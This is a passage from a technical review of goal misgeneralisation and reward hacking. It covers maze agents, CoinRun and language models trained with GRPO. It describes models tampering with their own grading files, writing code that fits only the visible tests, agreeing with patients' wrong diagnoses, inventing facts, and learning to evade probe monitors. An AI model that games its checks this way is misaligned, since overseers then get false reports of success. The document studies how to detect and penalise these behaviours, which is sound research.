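The main alternative to a penalty is to keep the reward unchanged and train on more levels where the proxy fails, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved a few of the coins in CoinRun. If the designer doesn't know which levels those are, minimax-regret training can search for them by measuring regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this method as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

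An agent's regret on a level is the best possible return minus the return the agent earns. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is in a side passage, 30 steps from the start. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best return is 0.999²⁹ ≈ 0.97, because the reward arrives on the thirtieth step and the first step isn't discounted. An agent that waits in the empty corner earns 0, so its regret is 0.97. When the cheese is in the corner, the same agent has no regret.

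A second program, called the adversary, searches for the mix of levels that gives the agent the highest average regret. The agent trains on those levels, and the adversary searches again. The aim is a policy whose highest regret, over every mix the adversary could choose, is as low as possible. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving it away from the corner until the agent stops ignoring it.

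Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looks for levels where the agent earns little, instead of levels with high regret, and their agents did badly even on ordinary levels. In most of the training mixes for the corner maze, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable because walls cut the agent off from the cheese. The agent can learn nothing about cheese from such a level. Its regret there is zero, since the best possible return is also zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret would not favour the level.

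### What the theorem guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ordinary training can settle on the proxy when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal make up no more than a share ε of training, where ε is the shortfall that training tolerates. They also proved, for minimax regret, that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary can choose.

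The agent observes the whole level, so a single policy could play every level perfectly, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, and so an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

An agent that always goes to the corner has a maximum regret close to 1, no matter how rarely the cheese appears elsewhere in training, so minimax-regret training with a small ε would rule it out.

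The guarantee assumes that the levels the agent meets after training lie within the adversary's range, and that the reward is correct even on rare and peculiar levels. The theorem also assumes, but doesn't prove, that training comes close to the minimax policy. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the guarantee still holds, but weakens from ε to ε + η.

The agent can't see into the arms of the T-maze, so the assumption that it observes the whole level fails there. If the target is on the left, the best policy is to turn left without reading the sign, which earns 1. Always going left therefore has a regret of 0 on left-arm levels and 1 on right-arm levels, while reading the sign has a regret of 0.05 on both. The minimax-regret policy is to read the sign, however rare right-arm levels are in ordinary training, as long as the adversary can produce them. This requires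 no penalty.

The agent gives up a little reward in return. If the target is on the left in 98% of episodes after training, reading the sign earns 0.95, while always going left would earn 0.98. The version of the theorem for agents with partial information adds this 0.03 difference to ε. The addition is much larger in a T-maze without a sign, where the minimax-regret policy is to choose an arm at random. That policy earns 0.5, so the guarantee weakens by 0.48.

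### How an adversary finds rare levels

Real training can only approximate this scheme. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random sampling of levels with two existing approximations. The first, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on them, and stores those with the highest regret. The agent trains only on stored levels.

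Once the agent has learned to go to the corner, its regret is close to zero on ordinary levels but higher on a level where the cheese is elsewhere. That level enters the store, and the agent can train on it many times. As the agent learns to reach the cheese, its regret on that level falls and other levels replace it.

The second method, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random changes to levels that the agent has just trained on and stores the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the agent's starting point but not the cheese. They could therefore turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but couldn't make a distinguishing level out of one that wasn't.

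The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's latest average return on a level from the highest return any attempt at that level has achieved, so it is too low if no attempt has done well. The exact version instead uses the best possible return, which a separate program computes. In the corner maze, that program finds the shortest path to the cheese. The exact version shows what the method could achieve with a better estimate, but it requires a designer who can already solve the task.

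The tests used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the levels sampled, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table shows how the agents did on distinguishing levels after training.

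| Task | Random sampling | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Succeeded from about 1% | Succeeded at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and Chests | Followed the proxy until the share reached about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every share above zero; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

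In the corner maze, the observation included a separate grid that marked only the position of the cheese. Agents trained by random sampling still ignored this grid when few levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy. They needed a much higher share of such levels than the CoinRun agents, for which 2% was enough to sharply reduce the problem. The failing agents still scored well on the proxy goal, so they didn't fail just because they couldn't navigate.

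The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three tasks even when only one sampled level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal. At that rate, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million levels that random sampling would draw over a full run in the corner maze would have the cheese outside the corner.

### Where minimax-regret training fell short

With the practical estimate, every method failed when too few of the sampled levels had the cheese outside the corner. When there were no such levels, an adversary that couldn't move the cheese had none to amplify. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese to any open square, and it prevented goal misgeneralisation even when every sampled level had the cheese in the corner.

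The failure in Keys and Chests came from the regret estimate. A level with only three chests rarely gives a high return by chance, so the highest recorded return is often far below what a good agent could achieve. The estimated regret is then too low, so the adversary passes over the levels that the agent most needs. ACCEL did worse than the simpler replay method here, apparently because its greater freedom made the faulty estimates more harmful.

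This result complicates Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument that the approach should improve as AI systems become more capable. They expect more capable adversaries to be better at finding the rare levels where the agent fails. More advanced adversaries did generally help in their experiments, but the advantage depended on an accurate measure of regret, and the best possible return becomes harder to find as tasks become more complex.

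The researchers also tested one trained agent from each setting on 122 levels that differed only in the cheese's position. Some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular places. In the two cheese tasks, the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes to run instead of 40, because they need extra attempts to estimate regret.

### Considering more than one goal

Armstrong and colleagues used a different method in CoinRun, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). It works out several goals that would explain the training rewards, without any reward information from levels with displaced coins.

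The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saved images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these unlabelled images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and the other for getting the coin.

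A cautious version of the agent maximised the average of the two rewards. Achieving both goals was therefore worth twice as much as achieving one, so the agent had a reason to do both where it could. It collected 65.42% of randomly placed coins, while the ordinary agent collected 59.13%.

In the other version, the program showed a person two images, each typical of those that scored highly under one candidate reward. The person chose the image that matched the intended goal, which gave the program one bit of information. The agent then trained with the chosen reward for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, and collected 71.70% of the coins. Some of the gain could have come from practice on the new kind of level, although this training was very short next to the original 200 million steps.

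Individual levels give clearer evidence of a change in goal. On the level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins overall, and the paper doesn't show how many of these failures came from dying and how many from following the proxy.

The cautious version works best when the agent can achieve both goals in the same episode. In the earlier maze example, the agent can reach the corner in 30 steps and then the cheese in another 40. In the T-maze, entering either arm ends the episode. If the candidate goals are "go left" and "find the target" and the sign points right, either turn earns half the reward, so the cautious agent has no reason to prefer the target. A conditional penalty would give it a reason to choose one turn over the other, but only because the designer had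 already decided which goal was wrong.

### What the designer must know in advance

The methods require different knowledge from the designer. The table compares them with the conditional penalty, for which no comparable test exists.

| Method | Must the designer know the proxy? | Levels where the proxy fails | Reward on those levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional penalty | Yes | Training must include some | Required |
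| GPT-4 preferences (Nait El Barj and Sautory) | No, if the language model identifies it | Required for comparing attempts; training must also include some | The learned reward replaces it |
| Random sampling | No, but the designer must vary the right feature | About 1–10% of training in the grid worlds | Required |
| Minimax regret (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | No | The adversary must be able to find or create them | Required |
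| Candidate rewards (Armstrong and colleagues) | No, but a person may have to recognise the right goal | The program needs unlabelled examples | Not required |

A designer can sometimes discover the proxy by inspecting the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The rules showed that the agent depended on these locations and hadn't learned to find the goal in general, and it got stuck in tests when the goal or lava moved. Getting stuck is closer to a capability failure than to pursuit of a proxy. Large neural networks are much harder to inspect this way.

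Designers can't always change the levels. *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object Goal Navigation* (2024) notes that some simulators may not let designers randomise features such as colours and textures, and that adding this ability later is often difficult. A designer who can't produce new levels can't use minimax regret, and can use a conditional penalty only if the proxy fails in some of the existing levels.

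When a designer can use either method, changing the levels seems better than adding a penalty. In the corner maze with random sampling, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of training. By the earlier weighting argument, a designer with only 1% would need a penalty of 9 to give a proxy-following agent the same average loss, and one with 0.1% would need a penalty of 99. The agent would still see just as few of these levels. Adding levels also gives more variety, because the cheese appears in many places and the agent can practise reaching it.

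Reward penalties and regret-based level selection might work well together. Suppose the agent has never reached the cheese on a particular level, so its highest return there is 0. It now goes to the corner every time and still earns 0. Its estimated regret, the highest return minus the latest, is 0, so the adversary ignores the level. With a penalty of 5 for ending in the empty corner, the latest return would be −5. If the agent had ever ended an episode elsewhere, its highest return would still be 0, so its estimated regret would be 5 and the adversary would keep the level. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

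## What do penalties do in language-model agents?

A language model that can search the web or run code is also an agent. Each tool call is an action, and a designer can use reinforcement learning to train the model to reach correct final answers. The maze agents' networks learned what they knew about corners and cheese from the game, whereas a language model starts this training with associations and habits from the vast amount of text it has already processed. These can become proxies, so results for one kind of agent may not hold for the other.

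The experiments below all used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty can therefore change what the model learns only by changing how an answer compares with the others in its group.

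### A label that triggered needless searches

*Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web, which helps with factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with maths. The researchers added a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue was a label resembling an entry number in a web index in one training run, a "reference" tag in another, and an instruction about how to format the final answer in a third. All three cues are spurious because none of them affects whether a question requires a search.

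The researchers then gave the agents maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the agent trained with the web-index label searched on 40.1% of problems that carried the label and 0.9% of those that didn't. The label raised needless searches by 39.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for an agent that had never seen the label in training.

The task reward did little to discourage this habit, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with the label and 84.4% without it.

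To remedy this, the researchers added a detector penalty. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, received the question, the tool's name and the agent's input to the tool, and judged whether a competent model could answer correctly without it. If so, the agent lost 0.5 for that call. A correct answer earned 1, so two such calls cancelled the whole reward. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the search rate on maths problems. The training problems also came from DeepMath, the harder set.

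| Cue | DeepMath, no penalty | DeepMath, penalty | GSM8K, no penalty | GSM8K, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 19.9 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 | 0.2 | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| Format instruction | 21.7 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 |

The penalised agents kept their accuracy in maths. On problems with the web-index label, they scored 92.8% on GSM8K, higher than without the penalty. They scored 55.2% on DeepMath, also slightly higher than without the penalty, but below the 59.0% of an agent trained without any cue. Each figure comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so small differences mean little. The drop from 39.2 points to zero is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it occurred with all three cues.

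### Did the agent learn when to search?

It isn't obvious why the penalty worked. In training, the cue appeared in every factual question and in no maths problem. An agent that searched whenever it saw the cue would have made the same calls, and received the same penalties, as one that searched on every factual question. The T-maze had the same problem when the target was always on the left.

The judge's verdicts may have separated an agent that searches at every cue from one that searches only when necessary in another way. Suppose one question asks for the capital of France and another for the birthplace of a minor politician. Both carry the cue, but a competent model needs to search only for the second. The agent that searches at every cue loses 0.5 on the first question, while the other agent loses nothing. With enough questions like the first, the penalty could have taught the agent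 when a search is necessary.

Two less impressive explanations fit the maths results equally well. The agent may have learned never to search on maths problems, where the judge counts every search as unnecessary, or it may have largely stopped searching on all questions. Accuracy on the factual questions was about 25% before training and about 55% after ordinary training. If searching accounted for this whole gain, an average search would be worth 0.3. If the judge then rejected more than 60% of searches, the average penalty would exceed 0.3 and the agent would do better by never searching. The judge might well be strict, because its standard is what a competent model could answer, and a small model may need to look up facts that a better one can recall.

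Results on factual questions could distinguish these explanations. An agent that had learned when to search would look up obscure facts, with or without the cue, and would answer easy questions from memory. However, *Spurious Tool Use* reports these results only for agents trained without the penalty. The evidence that the penalty preserved accuracy therefore comes entirely from maths, where searching was of little use. The maths results show that the penalty stopped the cue from triggering searches on those problems, but not that the agent learned to judge when it needs to search.

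### When the shortcut doesn't form

The researchers also weakened the link between the format instruction and factual questions, without using a penalty. When all the questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% were factual, zero at 70%, 1.4 points at 60% and 2.1 points at 50%. The shortcut therefore largely vanished once the factual share fell to 70%, although this result comes from one cue and one run at each level.

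In this experiment, somewhere between 20% and 30% of the questions with the cue had to be exceptions, whereas in CoinRun, displacing the coin in 2% of levels was enough to make a large difference. More exceptions may have been needed here because a needless search rarely makes the answer wrong, so even many exceptions hardly reduce the agent's reward. In the T-maze inequality e(R + p) > c, this corresponds to a large e but a small difference in reward between right and wrong choices. A penalty of 0.5 would increase that difference, so fewer exceptions might be enough. The researchers didn't test the penalty at different correlations.

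Cues related to programming had much less effect. When the researchers added them to the maths problems, the agents made few extra Python calls on factual questions, and agents trained without the cues often showed similar differences. These agents had improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at all at maths, so they may not have learned to use Python well enough to associate a cue with it. The researchers then added the programming cues to factual questions, which the agents did learn to answer. This raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. A cue seems to work best when the agent has learned to use a tool and the cue's wording suggests that tool. The second condition has no clear parallel in a maze, because an untrained network has no prior associations with the upper right corner.

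### Penalising hacks that still earn reward

The other experiments concern reward hacking, where the reward itself is flawed. Here the designer can penalise every successful hack, without waiting for unusual episodes in which the proxy fails.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a simple environment for measuring such hacks. The model must combine a list of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the files used to check it, so it can pass the check either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. A separate calculation checks whether the arithmetic is right. The researchers call this the true reward and normally don't use it in training.

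Without earlier examples of hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to solve the puzzles without tampering. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. This taught the model to hack occasionally, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit until the model hacked in over 96% of its final test answers.

Khalifa and colleagues tried a flat penalty, p, for passing the check without solving the puzzle:

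| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the check and solves the puzzle | 1 |
| Passes the check by hacking | 1 − p |
| Fails the check | 0 |

This is a conditional penalty. The researchers used values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so even the largest penalty left a hack worth more than an honest failure. Hacking still fell below 20% at every value, and it fell faster with larger penalties. The true reward recovered and continued to rise.

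GRPO helps explain how a partial penalty can be enough. Suppose the model answers one puzzle eight times, with two correct solutions, four hacks and two failures.

| Penalty p | Reward for a hack | Group mean | Hack minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

In this group, only the largest penalty makes hacking less likely. If the two failures were also hacks, the group would have two correct solutions and six hacks, and any penalty would put the hacks' reward below the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation would then remove the effect of the penalty's size, so each hack would have an advantage of about −0.58 whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. But if the model never solves the puzzle, each group contains only hacks and failures, and the hacks stay above the mean for any p below 1. Such a penalty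 may therefore remove hacking from puzzles the model can sometimes solve while reinforcing it on the hardest ones.

Instructions to the model suppressed hacking faster than penalties but damaged its performance. The researchers tried two warnings against tampering. The model stopped solving puzzles altogether under the stricter one, and its true reward levelled off near 0.4 under the milder one. They also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to exploit the flaw during training and removing that instruction afterwards. The aim is for the model to associate hacking with the instruction. This method nearly eliminated hacking after training, but the true reward fell early on and recovered only partly.

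### Does the effect carry over to new tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues tested the penalised models on two sets of programming problems that they hadn't used in training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that did so by cheating. This share fell as the penalty rose. On HumanEval it dropped from 38% to 15%, and on the harder LeetCodeDataset it dropped from 14% to 3%.

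The penalty had targeted changes to how the tests worked, but on these problems the models mostly cheated by writing answers to fit the visible tests. The penalty therefore seems to have done more than teach the model to avoid one kind of cheating.

It is hard to tell how much more. The original model, before any of this training, cheated on 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions, so the penalised model still cheated five times as often. Training without a penalty had strengthened a general tendency to cheat, and the penalty may have prevented most of that strengthening. This would be useful, but it is a weaker effect than giving the model a lasting aversion to cheating. The cheating solutions were also identified by a language model, which agreed with human annotators on 86% of HumanEval solutions and 90% of LeetCodeDataset solutions from the model trained without the penalty.

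Filtering the earlier training data worked even better on the original puzzles. When the researchers removed the roughly 190 hacks from the 15,599 examples before fine-tuning the model, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any method they tried. They don't report how the filtered model behaved on the new programming problems, so it is unclear whether filtering also beats penalties there.

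To filter the data, the designer must check once whether each solution is correct, whereas applying the penalty requires recognising hacks throughout training. In these puzzles a simple comparison of the files can detect them, because every hack involves an unauthorised change. Filtering can't remove a habit that the model discovers for itself, and two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any earlier examples still learned to hack.

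### How accurate must the detector be?

Outside such simple puzzles, designers usually have to rely on imperfect detectors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested several kinds of detector with Qwen3-4B, running each experiment with ten random seeds. Their main task is a set of programming problems with a flaw that lets the model interfere with its own grading. Code that runs earns a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. Without a detector, the model learned to hack in all ten runs.

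The researchers first added penalties based on two realistic detectors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the answer. Most runs still ended in hacking. With the judge, the final model solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a model trained without the flaw. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

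To study the effect of detector accuracy alone, they simulated detectors by flipping a random share of the correct labels. The penalty equalled the reward for passing the tests. They calculate that, if the model solves 35% of the problems and the detector is 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Detector accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
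|---|---|---|
| No detector | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 |

A detector that guesses at random lowers the rewards for hacking and honest attempts equally, so hacking still earns 1.95 more, the same as with no detector. Honest attempts earn more than hacking once the detector's accuracy reaches about 83%.

More generally, let a be the detector's accuracy, s the share of problems that the model can solve, and w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. An honest attempt earns more on average if

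w(2a − 1) > 1 − s.

The left-hand side is the size of the penalty multiplied by how much more often it falls on hacks than on honest attempts. The right-hand side is what hacking gains when there is no penalty. With s = 0.35, the penalty must be more than 0.65 times the reward if the detector is perfect, and more than 1.6 times if it is 70% accurate.

The inequality is only a rough guide, because GRPO compares answers within a group and the model's ability changes during training, but it fits some of the results. Wong and colleagues found that penalties worth half the reward didn't reduce hacking. According to the inequality, such a penalty would be too small even with a perfect detector, unless the model solved more than half of the problems.

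The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. The model can learn to exploit a real detector's systematic mistakes, but not the simulated detectors' random errors. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a penalty based on it will work.

### Larger penalties, discarded answers and easier problems

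Larger penalties and more sensitive detectors reduced hacking in these experiments. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. The Pommerman agents that stopped placing bombs also avoided a penalty by giving up the task, although the language models apparently did so in a way that fooled the probe.

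Another option, which Wong and colleagues call screening, is to discard any answer that the detector flags, so that the model learns nothing from it. Screening doesn't directly penalise an honest answer after a false alarm, but it doesn't push the model away from hacking either. A hack that the detector misses keeps its full reward of 3.5. If most of the other answers in its group are wrong, the hack has a large positive advantage and becomes more likely. Screening was no better than a penalty when the detector was a language-model judge. When the detector was a probe, screening stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe couldn't recognise from the start.

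The inequality also suggests that models should be less likely to learn to hack when honest attempts earn more reward, as they do on easier problems. When Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems with easier ones, raising the share the model could initially solve from 20% to 49%, only 60% of runs without a detector learned to hack. Those that did started about 70 steps later than on the standard problems.

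An earlier conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, compared penalties with inoculation prompting on the programming task and a medical one. The best interventions gave about the same performance as training without the flaw, with no significant increase in hacking. The paper also emphasises that results varied between runs and that imperfect detectors made the problem harder.

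### Agreeing with the patient

The medical task resembles the proxy goals in mazes more closely. The model answers a question from a patient, who also suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. A correct answer earns 1. An incorrect answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, to imitate a human rater who likes agreement. Agreeing with the patient therefore works as a proxy for being right, and the episodes with a wrong suggestion are distinguishing episodes.

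Wong and colleagues observe that the model learned to agree even though a correct answer always earns more. But agreeing is the better policy for a model that often can't find the correct answer. If it always agrees, it earns a reward of 1 in half of cases and 0.5 in the other half, an average of 0.75. If it ignores the suggestion and is right 25% of the time, about its initial accuracy on the standard problems, it earns roughly 0.25.

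If a perfect detector imposes a conditional penalty p whenever the model agrees with a wrong suggestion, always agreeing earns 0.75 − 0.5p. This stays above the 0.25 that the model earns from its own attempts until p reaches 1. A penalty of 0.5 would cancel the undeserved reward, but agreement would still earn twice as much as the model's own attempts because the patient is right more often than the model. To do better than either policy, the model has to learn when to agree with the patient. The penalty can create an incentive to learn this, but the model also needs enough medical knowledge to do it.

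In the experiment, the basic probe penalty didn't reduce wrong agreement, while the judge penalty reduced it somewhat. Wong and colleagues then used easier questions and more sensitive detectors. They also used a more capable judge in the judge version and screening in the probe version. Wrong agreement fell by 23.2 percentage points with the judge and 22.4 with the probe, to about the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. The judge version lost no accuracy on questions without a suggested diagnosis, and the probe version lost 1.2 points.

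A third task rewarded the model for including many facts in short biographies, which led it to invent some. The improved judge penalty reduced this hacking by 86.2 points and fully suppressed it, but the improved probe method reduced it by only 9 points. The abstract for the ICML conference version of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% across seeds to 0%. The later full paper claims a return to the level before training only for some interventions, which is a better summary given the weak result for the biography probe.

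### A shortcut score inside the advantage

A designer may not have labelled examples of hacking to train a detector on. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, instead derive a detector from the model's existing representation of shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. The sentences in each pair were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a shortcut. For 60 of the pairs, they recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each sentence. Averaging the differences between the two sentences in each pair gives a direction, d, in the space of possible activity. The further the activity h lies along this direction, the higher the shortcut score s = h·d.

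They tested the score on two small models that could interfere with the grading of their programming answers. In about 97% of comparisons between a hack and another answer, the hack had the higher score. Similar scores for wordiness, formality and coding style did little better than chance.

Their method, Advantage Modification, turns each score into a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average. Only answers with a positive z incur a penalty. In the additive version, the new reward is

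r′ = r − αz,

and in the multiplicative version it is

r′ = r(1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))).

GRPO then computes the advantage from these new rewards. Wu and Tang apply the penalty before this step so that the group's mean and standard deviation include it. They set the strength α to 2.

The additive and multiplicative versions can give the same answer very different rewards. If a hack earns 3.5 and has a z-score of 1, the additive version reduces its reward to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for code that runs but fails the tests. The multiplicative version reduces it to about −1.6. But if an honest, correct solution has a z-score of 0.1, the additive version leaves it with 3.3, while the multiplicative version gives it about −0.2. Some answers in almost any group have above-average scores, so the design makes false alarms common, and the multiplicative version takes away much more reward when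 they happen.

Wu and Tang report that their method suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activity while it wrote its answers. They also compared it with a penalty from a language-model judge, but not with trained probes. They describe taking the score from the last token (piece of text) in the prompt, where the model's activity can't yet depend on the answer. All answers to one question would then have the same score and no penalty, so the actual method presumably differs from this description or compares answers to different questions.

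The method also depends on the other answers in the group. If nearly every answer is a hack, a hack's score is no longer unusual, and the penalty falls mainly on hacks that score slightly higher than the rest. The penalty therefore needs to take effect while honest answers are still common. There was little time for this in Wu and Tang's runs without a penalty. Both models tried to hack from the first step and mostly failed, then turned to honest solutions, and returned to hacking with a more successful strategy after about 25 steps.

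## What does the agent learn when the penalty misses its target?

A penalty can work exactly as the designer wrote it and still teach the agent the wrong thing. Suppose a maze agent has learned to go to the upper right corner, and the designer adds a second stage of training to break the habit. In the new levels, the cheese is always in the lower left corner. The agent earns 10 for eating it and loses 5 for ending the episode in the empty upper right corner. The table compares four rules that the agent could learn.

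| Rule | Second stage | New maze, cheese in the upper right corner | New maze, cheese in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the upper right corner | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the lower left corner | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the cheese, but never enter the upper right corner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the cheese | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With the penalty, the old habit no longer earns a net reward, but the other three rules all earn the same amount. An agent that goes to the lower left corner has swapped one fixed-location proxy for another. An agent that avoids the upper right corner has turned the penalty into a rule. This mistake is hard to notice because the agent still finds the cheese 99% of the time when a test places it at random on one of 100 squares.

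More varied levels would help, but a larger penalty wouldn't, because an agent following either of the wrong rules never incurs it. If the cheese is in the upper right corner on 10% of the second-stage levels, an agent that avoids that corner earns 9 on average instead of 10. Scattering the cheese on the remaining levels makes the lower left corner a poor guess too. A real agent might learn a mixture of rules, since the agents that Brown and Young retrained often kept earlier preferences.

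No published maze experiment appears to have tested this kind of substitution. The nearest evidence comes from detectors of cheating in programming tasks. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by weakening the tests, where it was allowed to edit them, or by writing code that worked only for the test inputs. The researchers rated each detector by how often it scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem, a measure called the AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5.

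One detector was trained only on problems with editable tests, where nearly all the cheating involved weakening those tests. It had an AUC of 0.99 on new problems of that kind, but only 0.67 where the model cheated without touching the tests. When trained on examples of both kinds, the same design reached 0.97 and 0.997. A penalty based on the narrower detector would discourage the first kind of cheating much more than the second, although Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model against it. Another design trained on the same narrow examples reached 0.96 on the unfamiliar kind, so the gap depends on the detector's design as well as its training data.

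### How false alarms tax honest solutions

A detector can also penalise the right behaviour. Jiang and colleagues used a rule based on hidden inputs to check 319 solutions that had passed the visible tests. The rule flags a solution if its answers to those inputs are wrong and are either copied from the visible tests, constant or empty. The table compares the rule's flags with the verdicts of a language-model judge, GPT-5.4.

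| Judge's verdict | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 82 | 7 | 89 |
| Honest | 37 | 193 | 230 |

The rule caught 92% of the cheating solutions and flagged 16% of the honest ones. The false alarms were honest programs that timed out, crashed or printed a constant because of a bug.

The researchers didn't use this rule as a penalty, but we can use its error rates to work out what such a penalty would do. Suppose a solution earns 1 for passing the visible tests and loses P if the rule flags it. On average, a cheating pass then earns 1 − 0.92P and an honest pass earns 1 − 0.16P. An empty file earns nothing and incurs no penalty.

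| Penalty P | Cheating pass | Honest pass | Empty file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.84 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | −8.21 | −0.61 | 0 |

At 0.5, cheating still earns more than an honest attempt that fails. At 2, the three options are in the right order. At 10, the model does best by handing in nothing, much like the agents that stood still to avoid a penalty. In general, if the detector flags a share t of cheating passes and a share f of honest passes, and a pass earns R, the penalty has to satisfy

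R/t < P < R/f.

With these error rates, P must lie between about 1.1 and 6.2. A less accurate detector narrows the range from both ends.

False alarms also make up a larger share of the penalties as cheating falls, because there are fewer cheating solutions to catch and more honest ones to flag by mistake. Suppose training has reduced cheating to 50 of every 1,000 passing solutions. With the same error rates, the detector flags 46 of the cheating solutions and about 153 of the honest ones, so more than three quarters of the penalties fall on honest work.

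### A model that stopped handing in solutions

Jiang and colleagues observed both ends of this range when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. A solution earned 1 for passing the visible tests and lost λψ, where ψ is a detector's score between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each run lasted at least 120 steps, and some continued to step 240 or 360. The researchers tested the model on 60 new problems every 20 steps. The instructions explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs for the visible tests, so these experiments don't measure how often the model would cheat by default. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions to the new problems cheated.

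A weak penalty left cheating better rewarded than failing. In one set of runs with λ = 0.5, some training problems had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. The detector recognised cheating well, giving it an average score of 0.88, but a cheating pass still received a reward of 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. Over the first 120 steps, 81% of passing solutions to new problems were cheats.

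At λ = 10, false alarms became the main problem for one detector, a self-report probe. The probe runs the model again on the model's finished files, adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, and reads its internal activity. Late in the first 120 steps, honest solutions that passed lost an average of 1.99 to the penalty, about twice their reward for passing. Only 2.9% of them scored 0.5 or more on the probe, so clear false alarms can account for at most about 0.3 of that loss. The rest came from low scores on ordinary honest code, multiplied by ten. Counting only the solutions above that threshold would therefore have missed most of the penalty on honest code.

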